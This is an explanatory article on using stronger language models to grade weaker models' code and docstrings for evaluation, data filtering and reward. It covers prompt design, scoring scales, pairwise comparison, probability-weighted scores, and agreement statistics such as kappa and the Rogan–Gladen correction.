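# Stronger language models as graders of weaker models' code: how reliable are scores for comments and functionality?

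## What does it mean for a stronger model to grade a weaker one?

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is source code, so the models can write programs, and they can also grade them. Developers often have a strong model grade the programs of a smaller, cheaper one, then use the scores to decide what the smaller model learns from next. The model that gives the scores is the grader (research papers usually call it an LLM judge), and the model that wrote the programs is the student. "Stronger" means better at tasks in general, including writing code. A stronger model may not grade reliably, and its reliability varies with what it is grading.

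### One function, once around the loop

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the student produces this:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The line in triple quotation marks is a docstring, a description that Python programmers put at the top of a function for its users. The code below it sorts the list and returns the middle item, which works for three numbers but not for four. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the function returns 3, but the median is 2.5.

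The grader gets the task, the function and a rubric of written criteria, and returns two scores, for example one for functionality and one for comments, each out of 10. Developers keep the functions that score well and fine-tune the student on them. Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a small, chosen set of examples, which changes its internal numbers so that similar outputs become more likely. The student then writes new functions and the cycle repeats. If the grader works through the four-number case, it lowers the functionality score and the developers discard the function. If it matches the code to a familiar pattern and gives a 9, the bug enters the training set, and the next version of the student is a little more likely to repeat it.

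Two older kinds of tool can check parts of this. A unit test is a small program that calls the function with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Here, a test on the list 3, 1, 2 passes and a test on 1, 2, 3, 4 fails. A static analysis tool, or linter, inspects code without running it and reports problems such as unused variables, style violations and missing docstrings. It would find little to report in this function, because the docstring exists. But the docstring describes the function the student should have written, and noticing that takes some understanding of both the docstring and the code.

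The same problem occurs in real code. *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's report on a family of small coding models, reproduces a Python function whose docstring neatly lists six temperature bands and the message for each. The first branch checks whether the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, so the message "Freezing" can never appear.

### What the score is for

A grader can evaluate the weaker model, filter its training data, or supply a reward during training, and a grading mistake has different consequences in each case.

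When the purpose of grading is measurement, developers use the average score to judge how good a model is, and nobody trains on the scores. *DevBench* (2026), for example, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate code completions for relevance and helpfulness. Gemini's ratings tracked those of human annotators fairly well over 450 completions, with large disagreements on 11% of them. Such errors are acceptable in a benchmark if they affect all the compared models equally.

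Grading errors matter more in filtering, because the student model trains on every faulty program that gets through. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a strict filter in which earlier versions of the model gave each piece of code one point for correctness and one for style, and only code with both points stayed in. Developers also filter code that no student model wrote. The *Seed-Coder* team had a large model score 222,066 code files from GitHub, trained a much smaller model to imitate the scores, and used it to drop roughly the worst tenth of the collection.

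A reward acts on the student more directly. In reinforcement learning, the student makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Any consistent mistake in the grader's scores therefore affects what the student learns to do. Done well, this kind of feedback can help. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, describes a project that used a judge's feedback to align CodeLlama-7B with coding preferences. Afterward, the model's code followed the preferred style more closely and was more often correct.

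Grading is separate from writing the training data. A stronger model is called a "teacher" in either role, so evidence about one role is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. In *X-Coder* (2026), the teachers write programming tasks, solutions and tests, and a student with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trains on them. Training on 32,000 tasks from an openly available teacher raised the student's score on a set of competition problems from 17.5 to 27.7, while the same number from a pipeline built on stronger proprietary models raised it to 35.9. The stronger pipeline also included a filtering step by GPT-5 that the other lacked, so better writing may not explain the whole difference. The result is still mainly about strong models as writers of training data, and it leaves open how well they grade.

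Some designs deliberately separate writing code from grading it. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), leading commercial models write the solutions, and a solution enters the student's data only if it passes hidden tests, so no model can favour its own work. In *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), a single model with 32 billion parameters did both for most of the dataset. It wrote the solutions, wrote ten unit tests for each, and graded the solutions from 1 to 5. A sample of solutions that failed all ten tests still received an average grade of 4.22, compared with 4.53 for solutions that passed them all. Some of the tests were wrong, so a failed test does not prove that a solution is bad. But because the same model produced the code, the tests and the grades, it is hard to tell which of them is at fault.

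### Why anyone asks a model

The obvious alternative is human grading, which is slow. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mostly because of the time, specialist knowledge and money it takes. For *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) recruited nine people with master's degrees in computing to rate short descriptions of functions, and collected 3,489 judgements. By comparison, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) published model-made grades for 5 million solutions.

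Tests take little effort to run, but someone has to write them, and good tests are hard to write for some programs, such as a web scraper or code that trains another AI model. Running thousands of unknown programs also means maintaining a safe environment for each, which *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) gives as a reason to judge code without executing it. Existing tests are also not always good. Before using CoderEval, a public benchmark of 460 Java and Python problems, Crupi and colleagues checked its tests. A function with an empty body passed for nine Java problems, and one that only returned a dummy value such as zero passed for 17 more. In 59 problems, the benchmark's own reference solution failed. They kept 374 problems.

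Tests can check functionality, but not qualities such as whether the comments will help the next programmer follow the code.

A functionality grade predicts whether code works, which anyone can check by testing it. The grading prompt in *Socratic Students* (2025) makes this explicit by reserving the top score for code that "would pass all test cases". The grader may predict badly and the tests may be poor, but better tests can show whether the grade was right.

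Comments have no equivalent. Part of a docstring's quality is factual. For example, "Return the median" is false of the function above, and one test with four numbers shows it. The rest depends on readers, who may differ on whether the docstring should mention that an empty list causes an error, or whether one line is enough. *AI-Mediated Code Comment Improvement* (2025) reports that programmers' reasons for preferring one comment to another fell into seven kinds of quality. *Seed-Coder* mentions that experts who assemble training data disagree about code with very extensive comments, which some value as explanation and others regard as padding that crowds out the code.

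Comment quality still isn't arbitrary, since people who know what they are supposed to be rating can agree rather well about content. In an older set of human ratings, Crupi and colleagues found agreement of only about 0.2 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) on whether a summary covered what the code does. Their own raters, who had written guidance on how to interpret the scores, reached 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. The summaries and raters were also different, so the guidance can't explain all of the improvement. These raters agreed less about conciseness, at just under 0.6, and a model's scores for comments can hardly be more certain than those of the readers it stands in for.

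### Stories, then code, then everything

The practice took shape in 2023, and one of the first clear examples involved children's stories rather than code. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained very small models on stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then gave each small model the openings of about 50 stories and collected ten endings per opening. GPT-4 marked the endings as a teacher would mark a pupil's exercise, writing a short assessment and then grading grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening out of 10. It also guessed the pupil's age. One story from a model with 28 million parameters got 8, 7 and 7, and an estimated age of 10 to 12. The grades rose as the models got better at predicting held-out text, which is some evidence that the grades tracked a real improvement.

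Two months later, a Microsoft team that included both of them applied the idea to code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built phi-1, a small Python model, with the help of larger ones. GPT-3.5 wrote textbooks and exercises. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 existing code samples for their value to a beginner, and the team used those ratings to train a simple filter for the rest. The filter seems to have helped. A smaller trial model trained on filtered code solved 17.7% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python tasks with tests, compared with 12.2% after much longer training on unfiltered code.

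GPT-4 also graded the finished model, phi-1, on 50 unusual new problems. The team argued that pass-or-fail tests score an almost correct program the same as nonsense, and that good tests take a lot of work to write. GPT-4's grades didn't rank the models quite as HumanEval did, though the team reported the same ranking. On HumanEval, phi-1 scored 51% and StarCoder, a larger model, scored 34%. GPT-4 gave them 52% and 51%, and it put StarCoder ahead of a smaller version of phi-1 that had easily beaten it on HumanEval. Some of the difference could be because GPT-4 gives partial credit for nearly correct code and the tests don't, and 50 problems is a small sample.

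*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which came out the same month, studied the method in general. It compared language models' verdicts with thousands of human votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That result did much to make the case for LLM judges, but it concerns which chatbot answer people liked, so it is little evidence of whether a model can tell if a median function handles an even number of values. Software engineering researchers still took up the method quickly, with He and colleagues counting one study in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 26 in roughly the first eight months of 2025.

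### Why strength is not enough

The same 2023 study shows that a model that can solve a problem may still misjudge other answers to it. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. Some of the questions were elementary problems it could solve when asked separately, but it tended to follow a wrong solution that was already in the prompt. Asking the same model to reason step by step cut the failures to six, and giving it a reference solution cut them to three.

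GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer graders are far better. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of difficult answer pairs, a judge built on GPT-4o scored about 57%, not much better than guessing. By the following summer, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a nearly perfect score on it. *CodeJudgeBench* reports that result, but it also found that every judge it tested did substantially worse on the benchmark's own, harder programming problems. Stronger models are therefore better graders until the problems get too hard for them, and a score on one set of problems isn't enough to tell where that limit lies on another.

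More reasoning effort doesn't guarantee better grading either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), raising the judges' reasoning effort changed their overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the reference labels, so agreement between two strong models may not mean that both are right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters more closely than one large judge did. Judges from different families are presumably less likely to all make the same mistake.

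Model size is also a poor guide to grading ability in other fields. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether any of six models could replace a randomly drawn human reviewer. Two passed on human-written answers: Claude Opus 4.7, a large model, and GPT-5.4-mini, a small one. Several models larger than GPT-5.4-mini failed. When measured against a single expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written answers but failed completely on answers written by language models, which are the kind a grader in a teacher-student loop reads.

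Greater knowledge can even make a grader less reliable. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judge models reference answers that contradicted what they had learned, and the judges often ignored the reference and graded from their own knowledge. The experiment covered only factual questions, but the same could happen with code. If the task had asked for the upper of the two middle values whenever the list has an even length, the student's function would be correct, but a grader relying on the usual definition of a median might well fail it. For comments, the grader has no correct answer to check against, only people's preferences. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that even the best models predicted developers' choices between pieces of code less well than other people did, though the human comparison rests on only 30 examples.

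The share of faulty programs in the new training set also depends on how often the student is right. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of faulty ones. If the student gets 80 programs in 100 right, the grader accepts 72 correct programs and 4 faulty ones, so about 5% of the training set is faulty. If the student gets only 30 right, the same grader accepts 27 correct programs and 14 faulty ones, so about a third of the training set is faulty.

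## How does a grader turn a program into a score?

Developers write a prompt containing the task, the student's program and the rubric. The grading model replies in text, and a short script searches the reply for a number. Each step involves choices, and some of them can completely change the score for the same program.

### From prompt to number

In an early example for code, *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) had GPT-3.5 rate programs on one criterion at a time, from 0 to 4. The prompt first describes the criterion. For functional correctness, 0 means the code fails all possible tests and 4 means it passes all of them, but the prompt doesn't define 1, 2 or 3. It then tells the model to work out what the problem requires, compare the code with that, and assign a score. The problem and the code follow. The model doesn't run the code or any tests. The student's median function from the previous section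 works for lists with an odd number of values and usually fails for the rest, so a careful grader would probably give it a 2.

Developers can add a reference solution to the prompt. Doing so raised the correlation between scores and test results from 0.31 to 0.41 when Zhuo pooled the programs for all problems (0 means no relationship, 1 means the same ranking). It made no real difference to the ranking of programs for the same problem, which is what a developer needs when choosing among a student model's attempts. A reference can also change how generous a grader is. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had language models mark the code that 570 students wrote for a computer vision exam. On average, a cheap Gemini model marked 1.8 points out of 35 too low with the reference solution and 3.3 points too high without it.

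Researchers can also prompt the grader to give its reasons. A language model writes from left to right, so its reasons can influence the score only if they come first. Many prompts put the score first instead. The one in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), for example, requests the total score and then an explanation of up to 100 words, which can only justify a number the model has already written. The order matters less for newer models that reason before they write a visible answer. In Zhuo's tests, requesting a step-by-step evaluation first raised the correlation with programmers' ratings of usefulness from 0.55 to 0.58, and switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 helped slightly more. Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts for each task and found that reasoning first worked best for judging code, while a plain request for scores and reasons was the best compromise for judging summaries.

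The last step is to extract the score from the grader's reply, which might be "4", "3 out of 4", or a paragraph that mentions several numbers. Zhuo's script keeps the lines that contain the word "score" or the name of the criterion, collects the whole numbers in them, and takes the most common one. If it finds none, it returns 1, or 0 if the reply contains "N/A". A reply of "3.5" would count as 1 because the script doesn't recognise decimals. In a teacher-student loop, a rule like this would throw out good programs because of how the grader phrased its answer. Crupi and colleagues avoided the problem by having two people check every extracted score, about 100,000 in total, but a training set may need millions.

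### One score or several

*Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an early GPT-4 prompt for coding questions. The prompt contains two programs and instructions to check that each one solves the problem, is accurate and efficient, has clear and concise comments, and follows good coding practice. GPT-4 then gives each program one score from 1 to 10, followed by written feedback. The prompt doesn't specify how many points to deduct for a bug or a missing comment. Unlike the same team's mathematics prompt, it doesn't instruct GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before looking at the answers.

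In the summary-grading prompt from Crupi and colleagues, the grader receives a function and a comment describing it, and gives three scores from 1 to 5, each with a reason. Content adequacy is how much of the information in the code the comment covers. Conciseness is whether the comment contains anything unnecessary, and fluency and understandability is how easy it is to read. The grader scores functionality as 0 or 1 using a separate prompt.

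To see the difference, compare the student's function with this one, which is correct but has a useless docstring:

```python
def median(values):
    """Get the result from the values."""
    s = sorted(values)
    n = len(s)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

The scores below are illustrations, not the output of a model.

| | Single score (1–10) | Functionality (0 or 1) | Adequacy (1–5) | Conciseness (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) |
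|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's function | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct function, vague docstring | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Both functions get the same single score, so a cutoff of 6 admits both to the training set and a cutoff of 7 excludes both. Separate scores let developers discard the first function and keep the second, perhaps after asking a model for a better docstring. Developers lose this advantage if they average the scores into one number.

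Separate scores still measure only what the criteria cover, and none of the three criteria for comments directly covers accuracy. The comment "Return the median of a list of numbers" is short, easy to read, and describes what the function is meant to do, so a grader could reasonably give it 5 on all three even if the function returns something else. A rubric for training data should probably have a separate criterion for accuracy.

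Asking for several scores at once is also harder for weak graders. The DeepSeek Coder models (1.3 to 33 billion parameters) failed to return usable scores for more than half of the summaries, and Crupi and colleagues suspect this was because the prompt requested three scores. Asking about one criterion per prompt, as *ICE-Score* does, is simpler for the model but takes more calls. It also doesn't fully separate the criteria, because the comments are still in the code when the grader judges functionality.

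### Choosing a scale

A yes-or-no score suits functionality because it can be compared directly with a test result. Scales with more points allow partial credit for nearly correct code, as long as each point has a clear meaning. One way to achieve this is to give one point for each criterion met and add them up, as the Llama 3 filter did with its two yes-or-no scores. The prompt in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* uses a 5-point scale of this kind, with one point for a relevant answer, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on.

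More detailed definitions don't always help. Crupi and colleagues gave the grader the same guidance on each score that their human raters had received. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with those raters fell on all three criteria, in both Java and Python.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of a scale affects how closely model scores match human scores. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed only in range. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.84 on 0–100 and 0.81 on 0–10, where 1 would mean identical scores. These differences are small, and the best scale varied by task, with 0–10 doing best on open-ended chatbot questions. None of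 the six sets of items was specifically about code, so this is weak evidence for using a 0–5 scale to grade programs.

A model's scores on different scales can disagree even after they are converted to the same range. When Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores this way, its scores on the three scales agreed at 0.96 on average for moral choices but only 0.74 for the chatbot questions, where quality is more a matter of opinion. Comment quality is also partly a matter of opinion, so a cutoff of 7 out of 10 may select different docstrings than a cutoff of 3.5 out of 5.

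A wider scale does not guarantee finer grades. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 graded responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt got identical scores 67% of the time. Two or more responses almost always tied for the top score, which is a problem for a developer who wants to keep only the best of several attempts.

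### Alone or in pairs

A grader can score each program alone (pointwise), pick the better of two (pairwise), or rank more than two at once (listwise). Most of the studies of generated code that He and colleagues reviewed used pointwise grading, some alongside other formats. A few used listwise grading.

Pairwise grading can find differences that pointwise scores are too coarse to show. When the same GPT-5 grader compared 7,000 pairs of responses, it nearly always picked one, even though it was allowed to call a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found that these choices were substantially better than choices based on the separate scores.

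A forced choice can also create a difference where there isn't one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which gave the two answers to a question nearly the same score on average, with gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, respectively. The models still picked a winner when asked to, but on many questions with nearly equal scores, the winner changed when the comparison was repeated. Some prompts make this worse by ruling out ties. In *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), GPT-4o scores two answers from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.25, and the prompt tells it not to give them the same score.

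Repeating a comparison helps separate real differences from noise, especially if the two programs swap places. Jin and colleagues swapped them because GPT-4 was known to be influenced by the order of the answers. A verdict that stays the same after the swap is more likely to reflect a real difference, though it could still reflect a consistent bias. Pairwise grading seems more open to such biases than scoring each answer separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gave weaker answers irrelevant features that the judge was known to favor, which flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% for separate scores.

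The number of calls also grows faster with pairwise grading. Ten attempts at a task need ten pointwise grades, but they form 45 pairs, which take 90 calls if each pair is graded in both orders. A pairwise grader will also choose a best attempt even if all ten are wrong, such as ten median functions that all fail on even-length lists, so developers who want only working programs need a pointwise grade or a test as well.

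### Finer grades from probabilities

There is a way to get finer pointwise grades from the same model. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word, or here a single digit), it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Normally a program picks one token and discards the rest of this information. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used the probabilities to calculate an expected score instead:

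$$\text{expected score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \times p(s)$$

Suppose a grader scores two docstrings from 1 to 5. For the first, it gives a probability of 0.10 to a score of 3, 0.60 to 4 and 0.30 to 5. The expected score is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.2. For the second, the probabilities of the same scores are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, and the expected score is 3.7. The most likely digit is 4 for both, so a grader that always writes the most likely digit would score them the same. The expected scores differ because the grader gives 5 more probability than 3 for the first docstring, and less for the second.

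In practice, some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't scores, such as the word "The". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of the formula that divides each digit's probability by the total for all five digits, so that the five probabilities add up to 1.

Liu and colleagues introduced probability weighting because the models they tested usually wrote whole numbers even when asked for decimals, and often gave most texts the same digit. They tested it on news summaries and dialogue. On the summaries, weighting raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-4. By a second measure of correlation, GPT-4 did worse with weighting, although the team argues that ties inflate that measure. Weighting therefore breaks ties, but it doesn't necessarily make scores much more accurate.

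The weighting also requires access to the probabilities, which GPT-4 didn't provide at the time. The team therefore asked for each score 20 times, with the model's random variation turned up, and averaged the results. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) later used the same workaround, which takes 20 times as many calls. Zhuo left the weighting out of *ICE-Score*, partly to save money, and took a single score with the random variation turned off.

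Reasoning complicates the calculation because the probabilities then depend on the reasons the model has just written. If it has written "this fails for even-length lists, so it deserves a 3", nearly all of the probability will be on 3, so the weighted score will be close to 3. Another run might miss the problem and end at 9. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for grading image captions, shows that the true expected score is an average over all the reasons the model might give. One run approximates this average well only if different reasons lead to almost the same score, as they did in its experiments. If half the runs catch the bug in the median function and half don't, the average is 6, which matches neither verdict. Developers would do better to look at the runs that gave a 3 and check whether the bug is real.

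### Wording that breaks a grader

Some replies contain no score. When Crupi and colleagues asked eight models whether functions were correct, GPT-4-turbo failed to answer for only 7 of the 1,281 Python functions, while most of the smaller models gave no answer for 10% to 22% of them. Dropping these cases may bias the training set if the grader is more likely to give no score for long or unusual programs.

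A grader can also give valid scores that are useless because they barely separate good summaries from bad ones. Two of the smaller models, CodeLlama 7B and 13B, gave almost every Java summary a 4 for content adequacy. The human raters' averages ranged from 2.9 for the worst source of summaries to 4.7 for the best, but CodeLlama 7B's averages all fell between 3.96 and 4.02. GPT-3.5 varied its scores but kept them near the top of the scale, averaging at least 4.46 for every model's summaries. In either case, a cutoff of 4 would remove very few summaries. High scores aren't always a mistake, though, since the human averages for conciseness were all above 4.4 as well.

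Telling the grader to be stricter can backfire badly. The exam study by Habibullah and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt, which began "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant", with a harsher one. The harsher prompt called the model a "HARSH teaching assistant", told it to award the lowest defensible score for incomplete or buggy work, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The graders couldn't run the code, so they had to guess when this rule applied.

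Two human graders differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. Habibullah and colleagues treated a model as unusable if its average error reached 8 points, and the harsh prompt pushed 14 of the 17 open models they tested past that limit. Three of them effectively stopped grading, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, which gave practically every student zero when the human average was about 26. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, about the size of the model that graded *OpenCodeInstruct*, gave an average of 5.75.

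The two rules caused the errors, not the harsh tone. Mistral-Small-24B was still off by 25 points when "HARSH" was changed to "FAIR" and the rules were left in place. The rule against partial credit alone made two of the three models tested stop grading. It contradicts the rubric, which awards partial credit, and some models seem to have followed both instructions. In two sets of results that the team checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions with a score of zero came with an explanation that listed partial credit, which a script that reads only the score would miss.

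The leading commercial models did much better with the harsh prompt. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.5 to 5.2. On a second exam, in machine learning, the harsh prompt made ten of the open models less accurate but seven more accurate, because most of them had been giving scores that were too high. The same wording can therefore improve one set of grades and worsen another, so developers need to check it against human grades or tests for their own tasks. They can also use human grades to train the graders. After the team fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 graded answers from both exams, harsh wording changed their average error by at most 0.32 points.

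## How is a grader's reliability measured?

Habibullah and colleagues judged their graders by average error in points. Other researchers report accuracy, a correlation, or a statistic called kappa, and a grader can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Which measure matters depends on how developers use the grades. They need a correct verdict on each program if they are picking training examples, but only need average scores that rank the models correctly if they are comparing several student models.

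### Consistency and validity

A grader is consistent if it gives the same answer twice, and its grades are valid if the answer is right. Consistency is easier to measure because nobody has to know the right answer. Researchers run the same prompt again and count the matching verdicts, which is called a test-retest check.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran this check on three code judges, using the 5,352 pairs in *CodeJudgeBench*. Each pair contains one correct and one faulty answer, and the judge has to pick the better one. A judge that picked at random would repeat its choice 50% of the time.

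| Verdicts repeated in a second run | New programs | Repaired programs | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 85% | 93% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 59% | 66% | 50% |

Harder problems made the judges less consistent. For new programs, GPT repeated 93% of its verdicts on easy problems and 78% on hard ones.

If a judge gives two different verdicts on the same pair of programs, one verdict must be wrong. A judge that changes 15% of its verdicts between two runs is therefore wrong at least 7.5% of the time across them. GPT was wrong about 20% of the time on new programs when the correct one came first, so it probably made most of its mistakes in both runs.

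A judge can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Zhao and colleagues added a note to the prompt describing the first answer's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B then repeated 86% of its verdicts on new programs, up from 59%, because it chose the first answer nearly every time. It was right in 93% of cases when the first answer was correct and in 8% when the second was.

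Consistency also varies by criterion. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models score the same texts three times. On one set of summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 gave stable scores for coherence, but every model's scores for fluency were unstable. On chatbot answers, Qwen 3 was the most consistent model, but it gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61% of the time. Fluency is one of the usual criteria for comments, so a single fluency score for a docstring may be unreliable.

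*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a judge's consistency first, including across different wordings of the prompt, and comparing it with people only if it passes. That order saves human effort, but some consistency statistics don't measure the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examined one from exam design, KR-20, which measures how strongly the yes-or-no items in a test correlate with one another. It came to 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors, so the value mostly reflected the set of answers.

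### Pass or fail

Suppose a student model writes 100 programs, of which 30 are correct. The grader accepts 84% of the correct programs and rejects 77% of the faulty ones, which are the rates that Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, measured for GPT-4.1-mini on a similar mix. On average, the verdicts look like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
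|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 25.2 | 4.8 | 30 |
| Faulty programs | 16.1 | 53.9 | 70 |
| Total | 41.3 | 58.7 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of right verdicts, here 25.2 + 53.9 = 79.1%. The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty programs that the grader accepts (23%), and the false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects (16%). Reporting the two rates separately is useful because a false acceptance puts a faulty program into the training set, while a false rejection only discards a correct one.

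An accuracy of 79% sounds better than it is, since a grader that rejected everything would reach 70%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_e$ is the agreement expected from a grader that accepts 41.3% of programs at random. Such a grader would accept about 12.4 of the 30 correct programs and reject about 41.1 of the 70 faulty ones, so it would be right 53.5% of the time. Kappa for the actual grader is then (0.791 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535), or about 0.55, which is a little over half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The grader that rejects everything gets a kappa of 0. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with a similar gap between raw agreement (0.80) and kappa (0.59) on the same data.

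Kappa's weakness is that it depends on the share of correct programs as well as on the grader. If the student improves until 90 of its 100 programs are correct, the same grader's accuracy rises to 83% but its kappa falls to 0.40. Kappa falls because chance agreement is higher when most programs are correct and the grader accepts most of them. Two kappas are therefore hard to compare unless the share of correct programs was similar.

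The false acceptance and false rejection rates don't depend on the mix in this way, so they are the most useful figures for pass/fail grades, with kappa as a summary. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends also reporting Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. J is 0.61 for this grader and doesn't depend on the mix either.

### Correcting the pass rate

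The grader accepted 41.3% of the programs, although only 30% were correct. If developers know both error rates, they can work backwards from the first figure to the second. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct programs, $q_1$ the share of correct programs that the grader accepts, and $q_0$ the share of faulty programs that it rejects. The grader accepts a share $q_1$ of the correct programs and $1 - q_0$ of the faulty ones, so its observed pass rate is

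$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1} = \frac{0.413 + 0.77 - 1}{0.84 + 0.77 - 1} = 0.30$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, 2025) apply it to language models used as graders and point out that the raw pass rate can be too high or too low. For the grader in this example, the rate is too high when fewer than about 59% of the programs are correct and too low when more are. If 90% were correct, the grader would accept only 78%.

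Even without correction, the grader could rank student models correctly. If three students get 30%, 40% and 50% of their programs right, it will accept about 41%, 47% and 54%, which narrows the differences but keeps the order. Roughly one verdict in five is still wrong, so a grader that ranks models correctly can be a poor filter for training data.

Mistakes in opposite directions also offset each other in an average. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. The correction likewise applies to only the overall rate. Developers can use it to estimate that about 16 of the 41 accepted programs are faulty, but not to identify which ones.

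The ranking is reliable only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for every student. Fiedler tested what happens when the rates differ, using biology questions answered by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen's answers, and its uncorrected grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model no longer gave a confident wrong ranking, but the uncertainty range for Gemma ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. A student in a training loop is in effect a new model after each round, so error rates measured in the first round may not hold in the third.

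### Scores from 1 to 5

Plain kappa is a poor fit for scores because it penalizes a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements larger penalties, then compares the average penalty with the average expected by chance. On a 5-point scale, a one-point difference gets a quarter of the maximum penalty with linear weights and a sixteenth with quadratic weights. The two versions can give quite different values for the same scores, so papers need to state which one they use.

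Krippendorff's alpha is similar, but it works with any number of raters, with missing scores, and with either pass/fail verdicts or scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good and about 0.67 as the minimum. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found an alpha of 0.627 between two language-model judges, just below that minimum. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave 94% of items the same score in three separate runs, so its disagreement with the other judge was not just random variation.

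Rank correlation measures only whether two sets of scores put items in the same order. Spearman's version correlates the items' positions in the two rankings. Kendall's is the share of item pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. If people score three docstrings 1, 2 and 3, and a grader scores them 3, 4 and 5, the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But each of the grader's scores is two points higher, so a cutoff of 4 would admit the docstrings that people scored 2 and 3.

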